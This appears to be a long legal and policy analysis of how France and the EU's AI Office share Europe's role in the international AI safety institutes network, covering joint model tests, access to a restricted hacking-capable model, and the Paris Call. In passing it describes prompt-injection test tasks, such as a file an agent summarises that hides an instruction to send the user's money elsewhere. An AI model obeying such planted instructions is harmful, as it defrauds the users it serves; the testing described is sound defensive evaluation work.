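The bodies that founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves as "technical organisations" in its *Mission statement* (2024). They make no treaties in the Network, and the texts they have published are scientific advice or statements of what members intend to do. France therefore does not infringe the Union's exclusive competence merely by taking part.

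The Council also does not have to adopt a formal Union position before each meeting. Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the procedure for such positions, which applies when a body set up by an international agreement adopts acts with legal effects. The Network has no founding treaty and adopts no such acts.

But France still owes the Union sincere cooperation. At a minimum, it should probably inform the Commission before proposing anything in the Network that concerns the AI Act, and listen to any objection. It must also respect any common strategy, though it may be hard to establish whether one exists. In the Swedish case, the judges relied on the Council's conclusions and a working party's minutes as evidence of one. Member states also discuss general-purpose models in the AI Board, but the Board is not part of the Council. Its minutes might help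 prove that the governments had a common strategy, but a discussion there probably could not create one.

Suppose in 2027 a Council working party agrees to wait for the Commission's guidance before proposing an international threshold for dangerous hacking abilities. Eight days later, French officials propose in the Network that evaluators classify a model as dangerous if it completes half of a set of simulated attacks.

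France could point out that, unlike the Stockholm Convention, the Network cannot bind the Union and has no votes for Europe to lose. The Court of Justice relied heavily on both points. The Commission could reply that France had abandoned a strategy it had helped to agree, and that governments elsewhere might now treat the French threshold as Europe's offer. The Commission would have a serious case but could lose. France's position would be much stronger if the working party had never discussed thresholds, particularly if France had also told the Commission about its proposal in advance.

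In the Network, the duty of sincere cooperation binds the Commission as well as the member states. Because 26 governments take part only through the AI Office, the Commission should tell them what it discusses there on the Union's behalf. If the Network's members negotiated a new political declaration, the Commission would probably need the Council's approval before signing it. The Commission would also be wise to leave national security to the member states, as the Council told it to do in meetings on the AI convention.

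The duty of sincere cooperation also follows member states into bilateral partnerships, such as Germany's with Britain.

### Two invented texts

Who may represent Europe in the Network under EU law depends on what the Network's members agree to. The two texts below are about testing, and either could begin as a proposal from INESIA.

#### Advice on test methods

The members recommend that evaluators give a model at least ten attempts at each task, publish the settings they used, and check their logs for signs that the model found the answers online. INESIA and the AI Office endorse the text.

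The Network has already issued something similar, a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

France is almost certainly allowed to endorse such advice in its own name, because the text contains no commitment to another country and does not change what the AI Act requires. France could publish the same recommendations in a scientific journal.

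One objection is that widely accepted advice could affect what a provider has to do, because the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using protocols that reflect the state of the art. This influence is indirect, since the Commission still decides whether a provider's tests are good enough and can reject the advice if it finds the science unconvincing.

The other objection comes from the Greek case, which concerned only checklists. But Greece wanted an international rule-making organisation to consider how countries should monitor compliance with rules already in EU law, whereas advice on measuring a model's abilities is useful whether or not any law applies. The two situations would be much more alike if INESIA proposed a checklist for deciding whether a provider had met its legal duties.

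The AI Office probably does not need the Council's approval for purely methodological advice. In the Swiss case, the Court of Justice called the amount and duration of the contribution essential aspects of the Union's policy, and a recommended number of attempts is hardly comparable. But the Court's reasoning applies to non-binding agreements in any area of Union competence, and no clear line separates an agreement from a list of good practices. The Office would be safer if the text included a statement that it reflects technical experts' views and does not commit the Union.

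#### Accepting test results as proof of compliance

In the second text, the members agree to accept one another's test results as proof that a provider has met its duties under the AI Act. If the American institute has tested a model for its ability to help attackers, the provider no longer has to show the Commission that its own evaluation was adequate.

France may not conclude this agreement, even if INESIA wrote the tests. The agreement would directly affect the common rules in Chapter V, so the Union would have exclusive external competence. France would also be promising something that only the Commission can deliver. It could join alongside the Union only if the Union empowered it. The Council envisaged this for member states if the Union cannot obtain 27 votes under the AI convention.

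The Commission could not conclude it alone either. The Council would have to authorise negotiations, approve the signature and later conclude the agreement, probably with Parliament's consent. This can take a long time, as it did for the AI convention. The Council authorised negotiations in November 2022, and Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), about three and a half years after negotiations were authorised.

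The Commission would need the Council's approval to sign even a non-binding text, and such a text could not amend the AI Act. At most, the Commission could say that it would consider foreign results as evidence and then assess each provider's compliance itself.

INESIA and the UK institute could lawfully make a narrower agreement to accept each other's results for scientific purposes, to avoid running the same expensive test twice. A provider could show those results to the Commission, which could still ask for more.

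### Whether France's separate seat is a problem

France's best argument starts with two cases that might seem to count against it. Greece kept its seat in the IMO and Sweden remained a party to the Stockholm Convention, although the EU had legislated on matters that both bodies dealt with. The Network is much less powerful than either because it adopts no binding rules. Under the Council's decisions on the AI convention, competences in other forums need separate assessment. France also has its own reasons to take part, including its responsibility for national security and the work of its national institute, which EU law does not prohibit.

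The Commission's conduct supports this view to some extent. About five months after Sweden's PFOS proposal, the Commission wrote to Sweden to complain that it had split the Community's representation. The Commission has sat next to France in the Network for two years, with no public sign that it has objected. This suggests that it does not regard France's seat itself as an obvious breach, but doesn't prove that the arrangement is lawful, since the Commission may have political reasons not to challenge a large member state.

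The argument against France is that the Network can influence EU rules without making treaties, and most other member states can shape the Network's methods only through the AI Office. If INESIA and the AI Office openly disagreed about how to test for dangerous abilities, an American or Japanese official could choose whichever European view was more convenient. In the Swedish case, the Court counted weaker negotiating power as a harm even though the EU and its member states shared competence.

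This argument is strongest if the two do not coordinate. For meetings on the AI convention, the Council provided for joint preparation and for each member state to send a representative in the Union's delegation. No comparable public arrangement appears to exist for the Network. Without one, the other member states may learn of a French proposal only after it has become the starting point for discussion.

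The argument for France is stronger on the seat itself, because none of the three judgments forbids a member state to take part in scientific cooperation in its own name. The argument against it matters more for what France does there. France needs little coordination with Brussels to present INESIA's test results, but a great deal to propose how regulators should use such results. If the members began to negotiate when a model is safe enough to sell in the EU, France would have to let the Union make any commitment, even if France kept its seat.

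## What the EU and France each did in the joint tests

Members of the Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. France mostly supplied test material and French-speaking reviewers, and later ran a test of its own. The EU's AI Office worked on cybersecurity, first helping to analyse results and then running tests itself.

| Exercise | Models | France | AI Office |
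|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | No documented role | No documented role |
| Paris, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Supplied a cybersecurity benchmark, reviewed answers in French | Helped analyse the cybersecurity results |
| Third exercise, July 2025 | Not named | Supplied tasks and tools, reviewed French results, ran its own variant | Ran and analysed cybersecurity tests |

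### The San Francisco pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) to test school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) thanked no other member by name and mentioned only their "input", so it is unclear whether France or the EU's AI Office contributed.

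The mathematics test is an example of what the members cooperate on. All three institutes gave the model the same kind of problems, showed it eight worked examples first and had it write out its reasoning. Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy and the United States 96.4%, although the two used the same examples.

The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. One was the limit on answer length. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it states its result, which leaves the scoring program with nothing to mark. The other was how the program picked the final number out of the text. If the correct answer is 72 and the model writes, "They sold 72 boxes in 3 days," a program that takes the last number reads 3 and marks the answer wrong. Once the teams had aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, a difference of about one problem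 in 16, with no change in the model's arithmetic.

The institutes could fix this mistake without sharing a legal position or agreeing on what score would make a model too dangerous to sell. Whether a program reads "72" correctly doesn't depend on whether a regulator or a laboratory checks it. But the same mistake in a hacking test could lead a regulator to overlook a dangerous model, so the AI Office has at least as much reason as a purely scientific institute to want such errors found.

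Debugging could not remove the differences between the teams' scores on the reading test, because no team had made a mistake. The American team spent more time on its instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it measured a score of 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and measured 77.5 and 73.3. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do will prefer the American approach, while someone interested in ordinary use may prefer the simpler ones. A regulator and a research institute could reasonably choose different approaches, because they want the result for different purposes.

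### A French benchmark in Paris

For the Paris exercise, Singapore and Japan led a study of whether models' safeguards work equally well in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore tested Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 with these prompts. Another model judged the answers, and people from the institutes checked its judgments in the languages they knew. The French team checked the French ones.

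Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The judging model's reliability varied by language. Its ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* Reviewers also noticed differences in manner. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, for example, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which speakers might find impolite.

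The UK led the cybersecurity tests and ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks. One was Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks. The other, which France had developed for its own use, contained 13,000 prompts, and the UK ran each of them ten times. The European Commission and other members contributed to the analysis, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

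British testers had thus run French questions on a French company's model, and the company's future regulator had helped to analyse the results. This could have been awkward if the members had wanted to judge Mistral, but they stated that the results should not be read as showing whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. Because Mistral had published the model's weights, the members also didn't need its cooperation, and they avoided the disputes about consent and confidentiality that arise when a developer shows an institute an unreleased model.

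### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK again led on cybersecurity.

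#### Fraud and leaks

The members tested two agents in nine languages. An agent passed a task if, for instance, it refused to retrieve a stranger's chat history or left out a password when asked to publish a file of social media posts. Depending on the language, the larger model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. The two models that served as judges often disagreed with human reviewers, one in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%.

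France contributed 13 fraud tasks and their tools from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. For example, a file that a user asks an agent to summarise may contain an instruction to send the user's money to someone else. The French team also translated the tasks, reviewed the French results and proposed additional measures.

The French testers then ran a complete variant of the test on a model they hosted themselves, with new instructions for the judging model. The original instructions had the judge first classify the task and then decide whether the agent had behaved acceptably. The French testers dropped the first step because the test's designers already know what kind of task it is. They added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, because an agent that tries to commit fraud but cannot operate the banking tool may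 look safe when it is merely incompetent.

#### Cybersecurity

The UK institute, the AI Office and the Australian institute ran the cybersecurity tests on two open-source models. They used Cybench again, along with 79 tasks from another public benchmark, Intercode. In each task the agent had to find a hidden string of text, for example by breaking weak encryption. The three evaluators started from the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Each then changed different settings to see their effect.

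In one set of baseline runs, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only about 10.5% on Cybench. Doubling the token limit made almost no difference, because the model that kept reaching the limit was mostly repeating itself. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting the testers changed.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A search of the Intercode logs found signs of missing files, broken connections and similar faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, therefore advises evaluators to check that every task is solvable and to consider excluding those that repeatedly break.

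The summary and the full report also differ on which of the two models did worse when testers made the output more random. One of them presumably has the labels swapped. Since the members did not name the models, the error cannot damage a developer's reputation, but it would be serious in a regulator's file.

### How the two Europeans divided the work

France and the AI Office did not duplicate each other's work in the third exercise. The full report names the AI Office only in connection with cybersecurity. It does not name France among the members that ran or analysed those tests, although France had supplied a cybersecurity benchmark five months earlier. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests, and leaves France out. Nothing published shows whether France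 and the AI Office had agreed on this division or had volunteered separately for different jobs.

Adan and colleagues went through the published record of all three exercises and recorded who designed the tests and who ran the models. They credit France with a design role in two exercises and with running models in one. They credit the AI Office with running models in one exercise but with no design role in any, which they call "execution without design".

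The label is somewhat harsh. Adan and colleagues count running one's own variations of a test as a design role, which is partly why they credit South Korea with one. The AI Office was among the three evaluators that varied the settings in the cybersecurity tests, so it arguably deserved the same credit. They also caution that the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's, and that a role missing from a report may still have existed. It is fairly safe to conclude that France contributed more test material than the AI Office did, but much less safe to conclude that the AI Office merely carried out other people's plans.

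The division of work left most official EU languages untested. Apart from English, French was the only one the members tested in Paris or in the fraud and leakage tests. Most of the 26 governments that take part only through the AI Office therefore learned nothing about how well safeguards work in their citizens' main languages. The members did not limit themselves to their own national languages, since they tested Telugu in both exercises and Hindi in the third one, although India is not a member. The AI Office could presumably have found people to review answers in German or Polish, perhaps with help from national authorities.

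Members can also continue the work in smaller groups. After the third exercise, Singapore and South Korea tested how agents handle sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as registering a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the test as a way for both institutes to share their expertise. INESIA and the AI Office do not appear to have published a joint test of this kind, though either could propose one.

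### The advice published in 2026

In February 2026, after the third exercise, the members published eight areas of consensus and five open questions from their discussions in San Diego. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should define a test's purpose in advance, report the uncertainty of their results and consider different languages and cultures. They also agreed that a test's settings should suit its purpose. This deals sensibly with the disagreement over the reading test in the pilot, because one evaluator can look for a model's best performance and another for its ordinary performance, provided both explain their choice.

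UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the European Union and France separately among the ten members and attributes no position to either. In France, the security secretariat SGDSN issued the text under INESIA's name. NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute, went further in presenting the text as its own. It wrote that its participation was meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised to keep advocating for US interests. The common text contains neither statement. Members can therefore agree on the same technical advice while giving their own publics different reasons for it.

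Several members then wrote articles on the open questions. INESIA wrote about what evaluators should prioritise when they have little time, money or computing power. It recommended first establishing what decision a test is meant to inform and which results would change it, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The AI Office's safety unit wrote about which opportunities or risks a model is being tested for, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the contribution from Canada's innovation ministry. The EU and France thus divided the subjects much as they had divided the tests, and each wrote as an evaluator rather than presenting a common European position.

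Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a longer guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in time for their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. It covers tests that a program or another model scores automatically. It advises evaluators to check a sample of these scores against human judgments, which makes sense given how often model judges and people had disagreed in the joint tests. The guide again lists the European Union and France as separate members, with no sign of a difference between them.

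The guide, written for evaluators worldwide, draws mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. The EU's influence is visible in a footnote about its Code of Practice, which requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. No French contribution is as easy to identify, though INESIA may have influenced the drafting in ways the published text does not show.

The Europeans may agree less than they appear to, because the members left the hardest subjects out of the guide. It does not cover how to interpret results, tests of a model's safeguards, or most questions specific to agents. INESIA and the AI Office could both accept the whole guide and still disagree about whether a model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks is dangerous.

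### Who appears for Europe

The reports use several names for the two European participants. Vij and colleagues list the "European Union", while Seah and colleagues name the "European Commission" on the cover and the "EU AI Office" in the cybersecurity chapter. France appears as "France" or "France AISI" in 2025 and as INESIA in the 2026 article series. The contributors' lists name people without their employers, so readers can't tell from them which of INESIA's four member bodies did the work.

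The variation between "European Union" and "EU AI Office" hardly matters in a report about token limits, but in a political declaration the first name would suggest that the member states' ministers had approved the text, and the second that only technical staff had.

The record shows that France takes part in its own right. It supplied its own material, ran its own variant and published under its own institute's name. No report describes France as acting for the Union or under the AI Office's direction, or the AI Office as speaking for France, though the two may have coordinated privately.

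A dispute over who speaks for Europe would be more likely if the members had to say whether a particular company's model was acceptable, which they have never done together. All three exercises took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by October 2026. The members plan further guidance on agents, according to UK AISI, and may well want to test agents together again. The AI Office would then take part as a regulator that can fine the developers of the models being tested, and other members might be more careful about what they show it.

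## Who sought access to frontier models for Europe in 2026

The Network's members ran many of their joint tests on models that anyone could download. Anthropic, however, chose who could use Claude Mythos, which it unveiled in early April 2026, because it considered the model too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. European bodies therefore had to ask for access, and several did so separately.

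ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, appears to be the only public body in the EU that has obtained the model.

| Body | Contact with Anthropic | Access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (outside the EU) | Early tester | Since April |
| BSI (Germany) | Talks by 11 April | None by mid-June, none reported since |
| European Commission | Talks from April, meeting in San Francisco in late May | None reported for its own staff |
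| ENISA | Offer by 1 June | Confirmed on 10 September |
| French public bodies | None reported | None reported |

### From the first talks to ENISA's access

Anthropic first gave a preview version of Mythos to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to about 40 other unnamed organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had comparable models. The Decoder reports that Politico then asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's BSI said it had opened talks with Anthropic.

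Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, said her agency had not been able to test the model but had learned how it works from personal discussions with the developers, according to DPA's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (11 April 2026). She expected upheavals in how organisations deal with security flaws.

The Commission was also in dialogue with Anthropic in April, and some EU authorities had received partial information, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. But the Commission could not insist on more, because the AI Act covers models on the EU market, where Anthropic had not placed Mythos, and its power to compel access did not begin until August. Other European officials could only appeal to the company. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued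 that all relevant institutions should have the technology to avoid distorting competition.

In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The following week, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led these talks for OpenAI, said the company had also started contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

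Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available to the EU. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) says the meetings were planned for 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates them to 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic confirmed on 2 June that ENISA would be one of about 150 new participants from around 15 countries, CPO Magazine reports.

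This was only an offer. An ENISA official said at the time that the agency had no active access, and the two sides had yet to agree on security. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the American government had ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the new version of the model, and from Fable 5, a more restricted version meant for wider use. Germany still had no access, though its government said it was in talks, and the Commission said its own talks would continue despite the ban, according to DPA's *Minister* (2026).

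Washington lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He said ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

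Bertuzzi (2026) gives a much earlier date for ENISA's access, writing in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* on 7 July that European authorities and ENISA had gained restricted access through Project Glasswing. Given the Commission's later confirmation, he was probably describing the June offer or an arrangement that the American order had interrupted.

ENISA may use the model only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer version, Mythos 5.1. An insider cited by Techzine said the UK institute did not have that version either, so ENISA's lack of access does not prove that Anthropic treated the EU worse than Britain.

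ENISA can use its access to study how well Mythos finds flaws in European software and to warn the people who maintain it, but this does not amount to supervision. The AI Office would have to judge whether Anthropic has done enough to prevent criminals from using the model, and it would need different tests. The Commission might argue that the AI Act now applies because Fable 5, which Techzine describes as the same model with more restrictions, is in general use. There is no public sign that the Commission has used its powers to demand access to either version.

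### Requests from France

No French public body, including INESIA, has publicly reported access to Mythos. In May, the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber (2026) relied on the UK institute's tests to judge that Mythos was probably a real advance, but it wanted an independent European assessment to check this.

The French telecoms operator Orange and the French bank Crédit Agricole were trying to secure access for themselves in June, according to Clubic's *Claude Mythos* (2026), which was published on the day Anthropic announced the American ban.

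Not everyone in France wanted access. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told a French parliamentary inquiry that Mythos should not scan the army's code because the resulting dependency would be nearly impossible to reverse, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. Mensch competes with Anthropic, but his concern is serious because the operator of a model that searches military software for flaws could learn where they are.

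In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, a parliamentary question published on 23 June, the French member of parliament Patricia Lemoine asked the economy minister whether France had a position in the talks between Anthropic and the Commission, and what limits it would set on the material the model could examine. That she had to ask three weeks after the offer to ENISA suggests that any role France had in the talks was not public.

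### The Commission's action plan

The Commission responded to the episode with its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence of 7 July. The plan proposes no new legislation and has no legal force, as The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* points out. Four of its measures concern testing or access:

| Measure | Due | Role of member states |
|---|---|---|
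| EU evaluation capacity | 2027 | Their expertise is a basis for it |
| Criteria for third-party evaluators | No date | None specified |
| Blueprint for structured access | End of 2026 | Their authorities may receive access |
| Secure testing platform | End of 2026 | Help to organise it |

#### The evaluation capacity and the criteria

The European Commission will invite applications to set up the evaluation capacity. It wants developers to have a European option when they seek an outside evaluator under the Code of Practice. The new body would test models and developers' measures against systemic risks, and would warn early of dangers in cybersecurity, biotechnology and other fields. It could not certify that a model complies with the AI Act.

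The plan mentions "emerging AI evaluation know-how in the Member States" but does not name INESIA or DE-AISI or reserve a place for either. Their member bodies might apply, alone or with private testing companies, but the Commission has not yet decided who would be eligible. France and Germany could therefore provide much of the new body's expertise, or compete with it for the same specialists.

The criteria for third-party evaluators may matter more to the national institutes in the short term, because they could exclude INESIA for its legal form or DE-AISI for its short record. The Commission also plans to bring evaluators and other experts together to improve their methods, which would give the institutes a chance to influence the standards they have to meet.

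#### The access blueprint and the testing platform

The blueprint is the most direct response to the Mythos episode. The Commission is drafting it with ENISA to explain how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. It should cover how to identify recipients and set criteria for different types, including EU institutions, national authorities, critical infrastructure operators and researchers. It should also include a mechanism for handling access and encourage developers to tell Europeans early about programmes such as Project Glasswing.

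The Commission states that the blueprint "will not introduce new obligations for providers", so a developer could still refuse access to every European organisation on the list. The blueprint would probably have saved some time in June, when ENISA and Anthropic had to work out security terms from scratch, but it would not have lifted the American ban. The Commission promises contingency measures for such cases, but these can only set out what Europeans should do without the model.

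Member states would be more involved if the Commission decided to buy access. The Commission wants to explore with them whether several countries could procure a model jointly. A joint purchase would give them more bargaining power than 27 separate requests, though the developer would still have to be willing and legally able to sell.

The testing platform has the narrower purpose of letting participants try out models on simulated infrastructure. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, will run it with help from member states and other EU bodies. Participants must bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so a German electricity company without access to Mythos will not get it by joining.

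The blueprint was still in preparation in September, according to Techzine. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published it, though it has until the end of the month to do so.

Bertuzzi describes the plan as mostly recommendations from a Commission reduced to negotiating with American companies. That is fair on access, but the plan's evaluation capacity would also address Europe's shortage of evaluators.

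### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France brought together governments, developers and researchers in its own name. About 50 participants joined President Emmanuel Macron's talks in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The talks produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The first list of governments that signed the Paris declaration, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), contains Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Of these nine, Finland, France and the Netherlands are EU member states. Germany and the European Union itself did not sign. Companies that signed include Anthropic,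 OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The declaration remained open to new signatories, so the list may have grown since.

The signatories want a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test protocols and results. They also recognised that the Network can help make results more comparable. However, only four of its ten members were on the list of 10 November: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

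The developers promised to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already works with the UK institute could therefore argue that it has kept its promise without giving INESIA, DE-AISI or the AI Office access to a model. The signatories did not name an evaluator, set a deadline or say which models need testing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

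Another passage fits the EU badly because it commits the signatories to safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. In Finland, France and the Netherlands, the authority for general-purpose models is the Commission rather than a national body. The Commission did not sign, and the three governments cannot make commitments on its behalf.

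The Union is not a party to the Paris Call, so the Call is not a case of dual representation, and nothing in the text suggests France was speaking for the EU. Still, a common framework for managing the risks of advanced models is closer to the subject of Chapter V than the Network's advice on test methods is. France should probably have informed the Commission beforehand, and may well have done so privately.

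France also chooses which international initiatives to support. In September, it had not signed an appeal by leaders from more than twenty countries for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France was asking other governments to sign a declaration of its own.

### Whether separate contacts helped or harmed Europe

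Critics might argue that having many representatives in Europe allowed developers to choose whichever was easiest to deal with, and some of the evidence supports this. Anthropic talked to the BSI in April and turned down the Parliament and ENISA in May. OpenAI approached the Commission and national governments at about the same time. Bertuzzi also reports that both companies preferred to have the UK institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power.

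The record of access fits this argument much less well. Anthropic offered Mythos to an EU agency, after talks with the Commission, while Germany was still waiting. If the company had wanted to avoid Brussels by choosing a friendly capital, a national body would probably have received the model first. INESIA had no reported access, so being separate from the regulator was evidently not enough to attract developers.

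Anthropic may have preferred ENISA to the AI Office, which can fine it. Both are EU bodies, so the member states could not have prevented that choice by giving up their own contacts. Giving them up would not have stopped developers from choosing the UK institute either, since it would remain available however the EU organised itself.

One argument for national contacts is that they brought Europe information sooner than the Commission could have obtained it. The BSI knew something about how Mythos worked by 11 April, almost seven weeks before Commission officials went to San Francisco. That lead matters if attackers will soon have similar tools. But the Commission was also talking to Anthropic in April, and nobody has published what either body learned, so the BSI's lead may have been smaller than the dates suggest. The BSI had also only heard the developers describe their model, whereas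 the UK institute had tested it and published results that anyone in Europe could read.

On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the second argument. Germany's BSI obtained early information, and there is no sign that its talks delayed or weakened the Commission's. A single European negotiator would have faced the same main obstacles to access: Anthropic's control over the model, the negotiations over security and the American ban. It is less clear that the BSI's contact helped anyone outside Germany, since the other 26 governments would have benefited only if the agency had shared what it knew, and there is no public record that it did.

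## One European seat, separate seats or coordinated seats

The EU and its member states could organise their part in the Network in three ways:

- One seat: the AI Office sits for the EU, and no member state has a seat of its own.
- Separate seats: the AI Office sits for the EU, willing member states sit beside it, and each decides for itself what to say.
- Coordinated seats: the same bodies sit, but they try to agree on their positions before each meeting.

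On the public record, Europe has separate seats today. The AI Office and France's INESIA both take part, and no published procedure requires them to agree first.

In practice, a single seat would need France's consent, because neither the Commission nor the Council has an obvious way to withdraw France from a scientific body it joined in its own name. The Commission could ask the Court of Justice to find the French seat unlawful, but its case would be weak.

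Another national seat would depend on the government seeking it and on the Network's existing members. If Germany applied for a seat for its institute, DE-AISI, the AI Office would presumably be among the members considering the application.

The EU and its member states can coordinate their seats without permission from anyone outside the EU. INESIA and the AI Office could start by exchanging drafts, but the Council and the Commission would probably have to act together to set up an arrangement that gave all 27 governments a say.

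### Three older bodies with several European members

| Body | Who sits for Europe | How the body decides |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Alimentarius Commission | The EU and all its member states | By majority, with either the EU or its members voting |
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | The European Central Bank and authorities from eight member states | By consensus |
| International Competition Network | The Commission and national competition authorities | By consensus, with differing views recorded |

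#### Food standards

The Codex Alimentarius is a set of international food standards on matters such as additives, pesticides and labelling. The UN's food and health agencies jointly run the commission that adopts them. The EU joined the commission at the end of 2003, and all its member states are also members, according to the European Commission's *Codex Alimentarius Commission*.

In the Codex Alimentarius Commission, either the Union or its member states exercise membership rights on a question, depending on which is competent. The Commission's rules of procedure require them to state in writing before a meeting who is competent for each question and who will vote on each item, unless a standing declaration already covers it. When the Union votes, it has one vote for each of its member states that is present and entitled to vote. If 20 of the 27 were present and entitled to vote, the Union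 would cast 20 votes and the member states would cast none. Any other Commission member can ask whether the Union or its member states are competent on a question, and they must answer.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 November 2003* (2003) contains the internal rules on who speaks and votes. On matters of exclusive EU competence, the Commission speaks and votes, and member states may speak only to support or develop the Union's position. On national matters, the member states speak and vote. If an item involves both, the Commission and the government holding the Council's presidency present a common position, and the side with the larger share of the competence casts the vote.

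The Commission normally circulates draft statements at least a week before a coordination meeting. If the meeting ends without agreement, the member states' ambassadors to the EU decide.

Codex also covers methods of analysis and sampling, the closest equivalent in food to methods for testing a model. The EU claims exclusive competence over them where its own law has largely harmonised the field. The AI Act requires some providers to evaluate their models but mostly doesn't specify the methods, and Codex treats research policy as a shared competence. The EU and its member states could therefore have a long dispute over which of them is competent to recommend a testing method, such as making ten attempts per task.

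They have good reason to have such arguments over food. World trade agreements presume that national food measures based on Codex standards comply with trade law, so a Codex vote can decide whether a country may keep a product out. The Network has no votes, and its advice has no comparable legal effect.

The Codex arrangement's less prominent rules on drafting and working groups suit the Network much better. These groups are technical meetings that take no formal decisions and that only some members attend. The Commission and any interested member state may take part and speak. They must make a "serious effort" to reach an agreed position and defend it, and must promptly send drafts to absent governments.

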